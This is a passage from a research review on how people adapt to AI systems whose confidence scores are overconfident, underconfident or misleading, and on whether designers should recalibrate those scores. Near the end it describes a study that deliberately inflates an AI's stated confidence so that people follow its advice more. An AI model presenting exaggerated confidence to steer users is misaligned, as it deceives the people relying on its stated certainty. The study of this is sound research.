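Full reversals are rare, so people reasonably start out expecting confidence to rise with accuracy. They may be most likely to encounter a full reversal through a software bug, such as an app that displays the probability of error under the heading "confidence". Li and Steyvers's results suggest that many of that app's users would conclude that the number was worthless, and might never report that it was backwards.

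## Do people still correct the bias when they only watch, get no feedback, or are told about it?

In the experiments so far, people mostly don't correct the bias under these conditions. People who never learn whether an AI was right take its confidence more or less at face value. Those who watch two advisers at length learn which one is right more often, but they don't adjust for an adviser's consistent overconfidence or underconfidence. Telling people that an AI is overconfident makes them trust its right answers less as well as its wrong ones, so their results hardly improve.

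### When nobody says who was right

Two online experiments, first reported in 2024, used photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's guess and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 70% of the photos in every group. Its confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third, with individual scores within 15 points of the average. Each experiment had 126 participants, 42 per group.

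In the first experiment, people practised on 10 photos and then did 30 more, without finding out which answers were right. After the practice, the researchers asked them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

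Participants had almost no way to tell how accurate the AI was. Their main clue was how often it agreed with them, and people identify only about 65% of these photos correctly by themselves. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would agree with an AI that is right 70% of the time on about 5.1 photos in ten, and with one that is right 80% of the time on about 5.6. A difference of half a photo in ten is too small to notice. The result is good evidence that people believe a confidence score by default, but it doesn't test whether they can learn to correct one.

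The bias still affected what people did. In the table, "adopted" is the share of disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer. The next two columns give the shares of the AI's wrong and right answers that they switched to.

| AI's average confidence | Adopted | Switched to wrong answers | Switched to right answers | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 30% | 17% | 6.5 points |
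| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 28% | 27% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 41% | 27% | 7.2 points |

The researchers report the fourth column the other way round, as a "disuse rate" of 73% to 83%. That rate looks high because it is a share of all the AI's right answers, including those people had already given themselves. People were right about 65% of the time unaided, so only about 35 in every hundred of the AI's right answers were left to switch to, and the calibrated group switched to 27 of them.

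People with the overconfident AI took many more of its wrong answers and no more of its right ones. People with the underconfident AI passed up right answers instead. Either way, a bias of only ten points removed roughly 40% of the benefit of having the AI. (Copying the AI every time would have gained about five points, so even the biased groups did slightly better than that.)

Without feedback, people can also fail to learn something much simpler than a bias in confidence, such as which adviser is always right. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answers, they followed consistently right advisers far more often than consistently wrong ones. When the researchers ran the same experiment without giving the answers, participants sided with the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time and the always-right adviser 38% of the time, a difference that wasn't reliable. The questions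 were hard enough that students got only about half of them right unaided, so they couldn't easily check the advice against their own knowledge.

When people can't check an AI's answers, they rely on its stated confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Participants apparently got no feedback on the answers. The AI raised their accuracy by 20 points when the label suited the answer (high when right, low when wrong), and by 2 points when the label was the wrong way round. However, participants saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together, so there was no consistent bias to learn.

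People treat human advisers much the same way. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser stated confidence of about 95% or about 30%, and was either right every time or wrong every time. Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way from their own estimate to a confident adviser's, and 60% of the way to an unconfident one's. Whether the adviser was right made no detectable difference to how far they moved.

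In another version of the experiment, participants could spend one lottery ticket to find out how accurate the advice on the next photo was. This was expensive, since they could win at most two tickets on a photo, and they bought the information only 22% of the time. Those with an unconfident adviser bought it an average of 1.6 times over five photos, compared with 0.6 times for those with a confident adviser. An overconfident adviser may therefore go undetected for longer, because people feel less need to check a confident answer.

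### When people are told

In the second city-photo experiment, new participants got three kinds of help with the ten practice photos. Before starting, they read that their AI was "unconfident", "well-calibrated" or "overconfident", with an example explaining the term. After each photo, they learned whether their final answer was right. At the end of the practice, they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. They then did the main 30 photos without feedback, as in the first experiment.

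This time, 76% of the people with the underconfident AI and 74% of those with the overconfident one identified the bias. The question partly tested memory, since the notice had told them the answer a few minutes earlier. But they did hardly better on the main photos than people who had no help.

| AI's average confidence | Adopted | Switched to wrong answers | Switched to right answers | Gain in accuracy |
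|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 45% | 32% | 20% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 59% | 29% | 27% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 46% | 32% | 20% | 8.0 points |

The gains for the two biased AIs were less than a point higher than in the first experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were still about five points below the gain for the calibrated AI.

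Someone who corrected the bias exactly would adopt the AI's answer in about 59% of disagreements, much like people with the calibrated AI. People with the overconfident AI adopted its answer in 70% of disagreements without help and 46% with it, more than twice the drop needed. Over 30 photos, they adopted about one fewer wrong answer from the AI, but also about one and a half fewer right ones. For people with the underconfident AI, the rate was 40% without help and 45% with it, only about a quarter of the increase needed, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

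The notice may have caused some of the overshoot. Its example of an overconfident AI claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Anyone who took 20 points off this AI's average stated confidence of 80% would conclude that it was right 60% of the time, which is worse than most participants could do unaided, so it would make sense for them to reject more of its answers.

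That can't explain what happened with the underconfident AI. The example for that group was an AI that states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so adding 20 points should have made people rely on the AI more than its accuracy justified. Instead, their trust in its accuracy fell from 5.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, even though the researchers had just told them that it was more accurate than its stated confidence suggested. Trust in the overconfident AI fell by a similar amount, from 5.2 to 4.4.

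The researchers suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence looks like a lack of skill. Participants may instead have remembered only that something was wrong with the AI's confidence scores, and rated it lower without working out whether the scores were too high or too low. The ratings fit both explanations.

Everyone in the second experiment got the notice, the feedback and the summary together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. But the group with the calibrated AI got the same kinds of feedback and a similar summary, and their trust in the AI's accuracy fell only slightly, from 5.2 to 5.0. Learning that an AI is right about seven times in ten doesn't seem to reduce trust much by itself. The more likely cause of lost trust is the unflattering label, or the mismatch between confidence and accuracy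 that it described.

The feedback probably did little to help participants notice the bias. An AI that is right 70% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to get exactly seven out of ten answers right as one that is right 80% of the time. The feedback was also about the participant's own answer. Because there were three cities to choose from, participants who rejected the AI's answer and then learned that their own was wrong couldn't be sure the AI had been right, unless the feedback also named the correct city. In *Learning to Trust*, the only choices were "Correct" and "Wrong", so the feedback always showed whether the AI had been right.

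Two other features of the design limit what we can conclude about telling people of the bias. The researchers recruited participants for each experiment separately, so some of the difference between those with and without help could come from who was in each group. The notice also gave the direction of the bias but not its size. Participants could have worked out the size by comparing the summary with the scores they remembered, but a fairer test would state it plainly, for example "when this AI says 80%, it is right about 70% of the time". The experiment shows that a warning label and a short practice session didn't help, but not that people can't use a correction once they have it.

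### When people only watch

In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, Stanciu and Fiser (2022) gave people far more evidence than ten photos. They illustrate the problem with two classmates who both scored 70% on a maths test. Anna thought she had scored 100%, and Emma thought she had scored 60%. If Anna is now 90% sure she can solve an equation and Emma is 70% sure, Emma is probably the better person to ask, because her real chance of solving it is closer to 80% and Anna's is closer to 60%.

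Sixty participants watched two advisers, both fictional people, decide over 120 trials whether a certain kind of alien was in the left or right picture. Each adviser marked an answer and a level of confidence on a slider, and then the true location appeared. After every 30 trials, participants saw how many answers each adviser had got right so far and how confident each had been on average.

Participants then made 60 bets of their own. They couldn't see the pictures, so they could rely only on the two advisers, who always disagreed. They got no feedback on these bets until the end of the experiment. Everyone did the whole procedure twice, with a different pair of advisers each time.

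Stanciu and Fiser measured the gap in stated confidence at which a participant was equally likely to follow either adviser. That gap should be zero for someone who takes confidence at face value, and 15 points in one direction or the other for someone who allows for a 15-point bias. The gaps in the table are the first adviser's confidence minus the second's, so a negative number means people followed the first adviser even when that adviser was somewhat less confident.

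| First adviser and second adviser | Full correction | Participants | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical advisers | 0 | −0.1 | −2.8 to 2.7 |
| More accurate and less accurate, equally confident | −15 | −13.2 | −17.4 to −9.6 |
| Calibrated and underconfident, equally accurate | +15 | −3.8 | −6.8 to −0.9 |
| Calibrated and overconfident, equally accurate | −15 | −0.4 | −3.2 to 2.3 |

Participants made nearly the whole adjustment when one adviser was more accurate, but none when the advisers were equally accurate and one was biased. With the underconfident adviser, they moved slightly the wrong way, favouring the calibrated adviser, who sounded surer, and 77% of them said they would rather work with the calibrated adviser in future.

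The contrast is odd because all three pairs called for an adjustment of the same size. An adviser who is right more often than another at the same stated confidence is underconfident by comparison, and adding 15 points to their stated confidence corrects for that. Participants evidently made an equivalent adjustment when one adviser was more accurate at the same stated confidence, but not when one stated higher confidence than the other and both were equally accurate.

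One explanation is that people kept track of how good each adviser was and leaned towards the better one. This gives the right answer when one adviser is more accurate, but when both are equally accurate it gives no reason to favour either, so people fall back on stated confidence. To correct the bias, they would have had to combine each adviser's accuracy and average confidence, and apply the result to every bet.

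Participants had enough evidence to detect the bias. Chance moves an adviser's score over 120 answers by only about four points, so a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy was clear from the totals, which participants saw four times. Stanciu and Fiser also point out that a constant bias should have been easy to correct.

The bets may have confused people, though. To make the choices informative, Stanciu and Fiser picked bets in which the two advisers were about equally confident on average. The adviser who had sounded hesitant for 120 trials now sounded about as sure as the other, and some participants might have thought that the adviser had changed. The slider also had no numbers, only a range from "I don't know" to "Definitely", so participants could have interpreted distances along it differently than the researchers intended.

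Stanciu and Fiser suggest that calibration had some influence, because the more confident adviser got a small advantage when calibrated and none when overconfident. The evidence for this is thin, since both intervals include an advantage of one or two points and individual participants varied widely in the overconfident case. They say the result needs replicating with other kinds of adviser before anyone rules out a simple preference for confidence. Their abstract from the year before, *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers?* (2021), describes the same plan but gives no result, so it doesn't conflict with this finding.

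### Thinking less of an adviser without using the advice differently

Older research on human advisers seems at first to contradict this, because it shows people trusting overconfident advisers less. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. A British Psychological Society summary describes two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. People believed the confident witness more until they learned that both had been wrong about something else that day, and then they believed the unconfident one more. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney likewise found that a witness's credibility depended on being confident at the right times, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained it.

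These are judgements about a person's credibility, made after a conspicuous mistake. To use a biased confidence score, people must also decide how much to rely on a particular "80%". Sah and colleagues measured both kinds of judgement in the same people and got different results.

Their first experiment had 184 participants, who saw five photos with advice, a confidence rating and feedback, followed by five with advice alone. Among advisers who had been wrong every time, participants rated the confident ones less credible than the unconfident ones (an average of 2.2 against 2.8). But the advisers' earlier confidence made no detectable difference to how much participants used their later estimates. Their earlier accuracy did make a difference, as participants moved 84% of the way towards advisers who had been right and 54% of the way towards those who had been wrong all five times.

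Stanciu and Fiser offer a good reason for this. An adviser who is always right or always wrong is equally useful at every level of confidence, so participants gained nothing by paying attention to it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can't adjust for an adviser's confidence, but it does show that a poor opinion of an overconfident adviser is weak evidence that someone has corrected for the overconfidence. The low trust ratings in the city-photo experiment are also weak evidence of correction.

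### Where the successful experiment differed

The table compares these results with those from *Learning to Trust* and the experiment by Zonca and colleagues, in which people estimated the direction of moving dots and then saw an adviser's estimate.

| | Li and Steyvers | Zonca and colleagues | Stanciu and Fiser | City photos, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of bias | 1 unit of log-odds | 20 points | 15 points | 10 points (about half a unit) |
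| AUC of the scores | 0.998 | about 0.63 | about 0.65 | unclear |
| Own answer to weigh | no | yes | no | yes |
| Answered, then got feedback | every trial | every trial | never | 10 practice trials |
| Advisers at a time | one | one | two | one |
| Correction | about 80% | about 45% | none | too much or too little |

The AUC for Stanciu and Fiser is an estimate based on their advisers' confidence, which had a standard deviation of about ten points. A calibrated adviser with that spread who is right 70% or 80% of the time would have an AUC of about 0.65. For the city photos, the researchers say the scores varied around an average but don't mention making them higher when the AI was right. If they weren't higher, the score on an individual photo couldn't help people judge whether the AI was right about it.

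People without feedback didn't know the outcomes, which is enough to explain why they took confidence at face value. But people who watched 120 outcomes also failed to correct the bias, so they must have failed for another reason. Being unaware of the bias can't be the whole reason, because about three quarters of the people who got help with the city photos could name it and the groups still did no better.

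A lack of feedback may also explain the two unsuccessful experiments. In both, feedback had stopped, or never started, by the time people's choices counted, whereas in *Learning to Trust* it continued to the last trial. But people seem to retain what they learn about accuracy after feedback stops. Sah and colleagues' participants kept favouring accurate advisers for five photos without feedback, and Stanciu and Fiser's did so for 60 bets. There is no obvious reason why what people learn about confidence should fade faster, though nobody has tested this.

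Noisy scores probably make the correction harder, but they don't seem to prevent it. The advisers' scores in Zonca and colleagues' experiment were about as uninformative as those in Stanciu and Fiser's, and people still removed nearly half of the bias. They did so even though they had their own opinions to defend, which Stanciu and Fiser's participants didn't. The two experiments measured correction differently, so the comparison is loose.

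That leaves two differences that could explain the watchers' failure, and these experiments can't separate them. Stanciu and Fiser's participants had to keep track of two advisers at once. They also never practised the decision that the experiment tested. They saw whether each adviser was right, but they didn't choose between the advisers and then find out whether they had chosen well. Participants in *Learning to Trust* could improve just by moving their acceptance threshold after each mistake, without concluding that the AI was overconfident. Someone who only watches has to reach that conclusion first, or something close to it, and then turn it into a rule for choosing.

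If this account is right, practice seems to involve more than being shown outcomes. The account would also explain why the notice in the city-photo experiment failed, since people learned about overconfidence from it but then had only ten photos in which to turn that idea into a rule. But those participants also had a smaller bias to correct, and their scores may have been useless, so their results fit several other accounts equally well.

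The advisers in Stanciu and Fiser's experiment were also presented as people. Jones and colleagues found that participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65% of the time), and that a good record helped the AI more. People may therefore learn more readily from an AI's results than from a person's, so the watching experiment might turn out differently with AI advisers.

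## What happens when the miscalibration is temporary or follows no pattern?

After a short run of confident mistakes, people go back to judging an AI's answers nearly as well as before, but in the most detailed experiment they risked less money on those judgements for the rest of the session. When misleading confidence scores are mixed unpredictably with good ones, people have almost nothing to learn, and the scores make their judgements less accurate. Participants in *Learning to Trust* had an easier task, because each AI kept the same bias for all 50 trials.

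### Five confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet on a simulated question-answering AI. Each participant saw 60 questions, each with the AI's answer and confidence score. They judged the answer right or wrong, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and immediately learned whether the AI had been right and what they had won or lost. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers. (The researchers had tried real trivia first, but some participants looked the answers up.)

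A control group of 39 people saw 60 ordinary questions. Two other groups saw ten ordinary questions, then five misleading ones, then 45 more ordinary ones. For one of these groups (30 people), the AI got all five misleading questions wrong while stating 70% to 100% confidence. For the other (40 people), it got all five right while stating 10% to 40% confidence.

Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary scores calibrated, but strictly speaking they aren't. The AI was right on 70% of these questions. Its right answers had scores spread evenly between 45% and 85%, and its wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. The scores did have high sensitivity, with an AUC of about 0.96. Someone who accepted every answer marked 45% or more would judge about 91% correctly, compared with 87% for someone who took the scores literally and accepted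 only answers marked above 50%. The control group settled at 92%, which is about as well as the scores allow.

On average, the control group bet 7 cents and judged 89% of answers correctly, while the group that saw five confident mistakes bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. These averages seem to cover the whole session. If so, about half of the gap in judgement comes from the five misleading questions. Only 20% of people judged the first of these correctly, and if they did no better on the other four, that would lower their average by about six points.

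The effect on earnings lasted. After the misleading questions ended, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question and the people who had seen confident mistakes earned 4.0. Those who had seen hesitant right answers earned 4.2, although their bets had fallen less. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that confident mistakes do more damage than hesitant right answers. The data on bets support this well, but the 0.2-cent difference in earnings could easily be chance because the two groups were so small.

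### Judgement and caution

The researchers also varied the number of confident mistakes, with 27 to 39 people in each group.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, after 40 | Judged correctly, to 40 | Judged correctly, after 40 | Earned per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
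| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

In the groups that saw five or more mistakes, judgement improved by 4 to 12 points after question 40, which Dhuliawala and colleagues take as a sign that people adapted. But people may have read the AI's confidence fairly well on the ordinary questions all along. If the earlier figures include the misleading questions, and people got a fifth of those right and judged the rest as well as the control group did, the figures for five, seven and nine mistakes would be 83%, 79% and 76%. The real figures are 86%, 80% and 72%.

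The five affected groups didn't fully catch up, though. Over the last 20 questions, their combined accuracy was about 86%, six percentage points below the control group's.

Bets hardly recovered. The affected groups bet 0.4 to 1.2 cents less than the control group in the earlier period and 0.4 to 1.5 cents less in the later one. If the earlier period includes the first ten questions, before anything had gone wrong, the gap shrank, but by a quarter at most. Seeing more mistakes didn't keep lowering bets either, since people who had seen nine mistakes bet slightly more than people who had seen five.

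Multiplying average bets by average results gives a rough estimate of how much of the lost earnings came from lower bets and how much from poorer judgement. In the five-mistake group, lower bets account for more than four fifths of the earnings lost in the last 20 questions. Across all the affected groups, they account for a little over half.

### Would an error-correcting rule recover this slowly?

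The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which moves a belief by a fixed fraction of each prediction error, can produce a slow recovery of trust without any special sensitivity to bad news. Suppose someone gives an AI's high-scoring answers a 90% chance of being right, and only their baseline trust changes, at a learning rate of 0.3 for both good and bad outcomes. Five mistakes in a row lower their belief to 72%. Getting back to 90% then takes 25 right answers, because successes they expected produce only small prediction errors.

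For their overconfident group, Li and Steyvers estimated rates of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. At those rates, the five mistakes would lower the belief to 59%, and it would take about 32 right answers to recover. The 45 questions after the misleading ones included about 24 answers with scores above 55%, all of them right. So the rule predicts that people would still be recovering for most of the session.

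It doesn't predict a recovery that stalls. With equal rates of 0.3, the gap between this person and someone in the control group should roughly halve between the two periods in the table. The gap in bets shrank by much less, if at all.

One possible explanation for the stall is that people gain trust more slowly than they lose it. If the learning rate after a right answer were only a third of the rate after a wrong one, the climb from 72% to 90% would take about 75 right answers, so little of it would show within 45 questions. The reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues offers some independent support. It found that people were somewhat less likely to change their rating of the AI after it was right than after it was wrong, even when the two outcomes were equally surprising.

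*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an older experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which some people first received accurate advice and others inaccurate advice, before everyone received advice of average accuracy. Those who had started with accurate advice reduced their reliance more than the others increased theirs. The paper suggests that this is because one bad miss makes people reconsider advice they expected to be accurate, while one good answer need not change their view of advice they expected to be erratic, since erratic advice is sometimes good.

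Long memory would also explain the lower bets. By the end of the session, someone in the five-mistake group had seen roughly 14 right answers and five wrong ones with scores of 70% or more. A person who weighed all of these equally would put the AI's accuracy at such scores at about 75%, which is a sensible reason to bet less. The fixed-rate rule gives old mistakes less weight as new answers come in, but people may not.

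Alternatively, the low bets may have little to do with beliefs about the AI. A right judgement won as much as a wrong one lost, so the way to maximise average earnings was to bet the full 10 cents whenever you were more likely to be right than wrong. Hardly anyone could have been doing that, even in the control group, so the bets also measure how willing people were to risk money. Someone who has just lost five bets in a row may bet less while still reading the scores as well as ever. Their judgement would then recover while their bets stayed low, which is close to what happened in the five-mistake group.

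The experiment can't separate these explanations. Dhuliawala and colleagues trained statistical models to predict each bet, and including a person's history improved the predictions. A model given only the current score was off by 2.9 cents on average, one that also used simple summaries of the person's past bets and results was off by about 2, and a neural network that used the whole sequence was off by 1.8. But the most useful piece of history was the person's average bet so far, so the improvement may partly reflect that some people bet more than others.

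### Distrust spreads to other subjects

In two more groups of 31 people, the questions mixed trivia and mathematics, and the AI made its confident mistakes in only one of the two subjects. Each person's bets fell by an average of 0.94 cents on the subject with the mistakes and 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the distrust carried over. The average bets were 5.0 and 5.4 cents respectively, so people distinguished between the subjects only slightly.

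Some carry-over is reasonable, since the same AI answered both kinds of question. In terms of the log-odds line, people seem to have had one baseline trust for the whole system and a smaller adjustment for each subject. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people also carried their opinion of an AI from one task to the next, whether or not that opinion was right. Once a person's belief at the end of one task is accounted for, the AI's real accuracy on that task did not help predict what the person expected on the next.

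### Failures that people got over

People don't always stay cautious after a failure. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator with an automated car that twice swerved hard towards the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. Drivers rated their trust eight times during the 15-minute drive. Trust dropped immediately and then recovered fully, and it made no difference whether the failure came early or late. Drivers watched the road more closely only while the failure lasted.

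The car gave no confidence scores, so the study tested only baseline trust. The drivers also rated their trust in words and numbers with nothing at stake, whereas Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants had to bet money on theirs. Collecting both measures from the same people would be useful. If their trust ratings recovered while their bets stayed low, that would suggest they were being cautious with money rather than holding a lasting belief about the AI.

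Explaining a mistake may help trust recover faster. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, people's trust fell after a single mistake and recovered better when they got an explanation of it.

### Misleading scores with no pattern

In the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, misleading confidence labels were scattered among accurate ones instead of coming in a single run, like the five mistakes. Participants answered each of the 20 puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and label and could change their own answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Across all 20, its label matched the correctness of its answer on eight, contradicted it on seven, and was medium on five. The AI raised accuracy by 20 points when the label matched and by 2 when it didn't.

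Fregosi and colleagues report people's reactions as odds, converted here to percentages. When people first answered wrongly and the AI was right, they ended up with the right answer 65% of the time if the AI labelled its confidence high, but only 14% of the time if it labelled it low. Misleading labels also led people to abandon correct answers. People who were right at first ended up wrong 32% of the time when the AI contradicted them with high confidence, compared with 12% when its confidence was low.

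Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, a person who always believed the label would have judged the AI correctly eight times, and a person who always reversed it would have done so seven times. The label was little better than a coin toss, so the best people could learn was to ignore it. When the bias is constant, each outcome helps people judge the next answer.

Participants had no way to learn even that, because they apparently never found out the right answers. The experiment therefore measures how much misleading labels harm people who can't detect them, and it isn't evidence that people can't learn. The size of that harm is uncertain, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order. The matching and contradicting labels belonged to different puzzles, so some of the 18-point difference could be due to the puzzles themselves.

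People did rate the advice as slightly more useful when the label matched (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the mismatch without being told. They may be right, but people who could solve a puzzle themselves would also have known when the advice was good.

Errors that look random may follow a pattern the user hasn't spotted. For example, someone who used Gemini 2.5 Pro for both professional and scientific questions would find its confidence score reliable on some days and not on others. The trivia and mathematics results suggest that even if they noticed the score was unreliable for scientific questions, they would also trust it less for everything else.

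### When an update changes what the score means

AI developers replace and retrain their models often, and answers that a new version gives with "80%" confidence may be right more or less often than the old version's were. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes the probabilities the model assigns to its next words much less well calibrated. The confidence an assistant states in words can be better calibrated than those probabilities, so it's unclear how much retraining would change the number a user sees.

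People who have learned the old bias well have the most to lose when it changes. Suppose a user of the overconfident AI in *Learning to Trust* has corrected for it completely, and accepts only answers marked 73% or more. If an update then removes the bias, this user will reject half of the AI's right answers and correctly judge 75% of all answers, while a newcomer who takes the scores at face value will correctly judge 97%. Someone with the 66% threshold that participants typically reached would correctly judge about 87%.

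Under the fitted rule, users would adjust quickly. By the end of the session, a typical member of the overconfident group believed that an answer marked 60% had about a 32% chance of being right. Four right answers at that score would raise this belief above 50%, even if the person learned nothing from answers with other scores. The bets in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment are a reason to doubt that real users would adjust so quickly.

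Nobody seems to have tested this directly by changing an AI's calibration during use while keeping its accuracy the same. The closest recent work, Liu's *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), is about changes in accuracy. It reanalysed an older chess experiment with 100 participants in which the quality of the AI's advice changed after 20 of the 30 trials. In the group whose AI went from 80% to 20% accuracy, people chose a good move 70% of the time before the change, 21% in the next five trials and 33% in the last five. The moves they picked before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop in quality. The 21% almost exactly matches the AI's accuracy after the change, as it would if people were still following the advice nearly every time.

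Liu also finds that only 8% of people got back to at least 90% of their earlier performance. That is a hard target, because the earlier performance depended on good advice. A person who adapted perfectly would ignore the AI and rely on their own chess skill. The rise from 21% to 33% in a few trials is better evidence of learning, though ten trials are too few to show where the rise would have stopped.

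*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that the joint performance of people and AI has dropped substantially after updates to the AI, then returned as users readjusted, and argues that this recovery takes longer when users can't tell what has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse.

Experienced users may be the slowest to notice when an AI's calibration changes. In Biswas and colleagues' data, people changed their rating of the AI on about 37% of the first three trials of a task and on 29% to 33% of later trials.

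Telling people to be sceptical doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave 131 people image-classification advice that got worse for part of the experiment. Participants told to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions.

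## Should designers correct the score or leave users to adapt?

Designers should usually correct a consistent bias themselves. A short calculation on a couple of hundred checked answers can remove most of it for every user from the first day. If users are left to adapt, each one has to make some mistakes first.

Li and Steyvers argue that if people can compensate for miscalibration, designers may be able to release less well calibrated systems without making people's decisions worse. Otherwise, designers need to prioritise calibration, which may reduce accuracy or fairness, or require more spending on computing and data. Participants in their study did learn to compensate for scores that were consistently too high or too low, which favours leaving users to adapt.

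However, the trade-off matters mainly when improving calibration requires changing the model. If the scores still rise with the true chance of being right, a designer can adjust them without making the answers less accurate. Some definitions of fairness do conflict with calibration, but leaving the correction to users doesn't avoid that conflict, because a doctor who has learned that "90%" means 77% acts on the same probability as one who reads 77% on the screen.

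### A machine can learn the same two numbers

The usual tool is Platt scaling. The developer takes a set of answers that someone has checked and fits a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is right from the log-odds of its stated confidence $c$. Users then see the fitted probability $\hat c$ instead:

$$\log\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Li and Steyvers use the same line to describe a person's beliefs, so the regression estimates the intercept $b$ and slope $w$ that a user would otherwise have to learn. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that Platt scaling improved calibration more consistently than three other standard methods.

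In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven small models on grade-school science questions and on questions built around popular misconceptions. Platt scaling, fitted on 200 checked questions each time, reduced the expected calibration error in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, and the average error fell from 34 points to between five and six. In the remaining combination, which had the smallest error to begin with, the error rose from 2.3 points to 3.3.

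Adjusting only the slope, a method called temperature scaling, often wasn't enough. Gemma 3 1B got about a quarter of the science questions right, and its calibration error was 69 points. Temperature scaling reduced the error only to 26 points, because changing the slope can pull a score towards 50% but never past it. Adjusting the intercept as well reduced the error to 3 points.

Even then, Gemma's corrected score was almost useless for choosing which answers to check. Its AUC was 0.52, so a user could learn little more from it than that each answer had about a one-in-four chance of being right. None of the 22 combinations had an AUC above 0.66, and neither Platt scaling nor an experienced user could have raised any of these AUCs.

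Fitting a correction may take even fewer examples. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) studied scores calculated from the probabilities that models assign to their own words when answering maths questions. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps instead of a straight line, often worked with as few as 50 examples. Participants in *Learning to Trust* also saw 50 outcomes. So where users get enough feedback to adapt, a machine could often learn the correction from the same outcomes, if someone records them.

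### When the machine's correction fails

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method for developers who have no answer key, which uses agreement between a model's answers instead. When the researchers fitted it on some languages and tested it on others, the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. But one variant did worse than the raw probabilities when they fitted it on one maths test and applied it to another.

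A more common problem is that users ask different questions from the ones the developer checked. In Shen's study, the best slope-only correction for Qwen2.5-7B would turn a stated 90% into 91% on the science questions and 56% on the misconception questions. Ma and colleagues found that corrections fitted on one dataset often transferred unevenly to others. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that correcting image classifiers' scores could make their calibration worse when the images changed severely.

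Developers can sometimes give more weight to checked answers to questions like those users ask. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), one common form of this weighting requires that the checked set include every kind of question users ask, and that the chance of a right answer to each kind be the same in the checked set as in use.

Users have an advantage over developers because they see the outcomes of their own questions. A programmer who works in an unusual language can learn how often the AI's "80%" answers are right in that language, while the developer's correction reflects the average customer. Software could do the same by recording outcomes on the programmer's computer and refitting the correction's two numbers.

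### Exaggerating the score on purpose

If people give an AI's advice too little weight, a calibrated score may not lead to the best decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested whether exaggerating the AI's confidence would help.

They first recruited 49 to 79 people for each of four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, identifying the city in a photo, spotting sarcasm, and guessing a person's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants gave their answer and confidence on a single slider, then saw the advice and could move the slider. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated and right about 80% of the time. Participants knew the advice's overall accuracy but never learned which answers were right.

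They changed their response only about half the time and got 74% to 77% of answers right, depending on the task. They would have done better by copying the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these reactions, then used it to find the confidence relabelling that should produce the best final answers. Like Platt scaling, the relabelling applied a slope and an intercept to the log-odds. The best intercept was large, which made even low-confidence advice look fairly confident. If the slope and intercept were both 1, for example, 60% confidence would appear as 80%.

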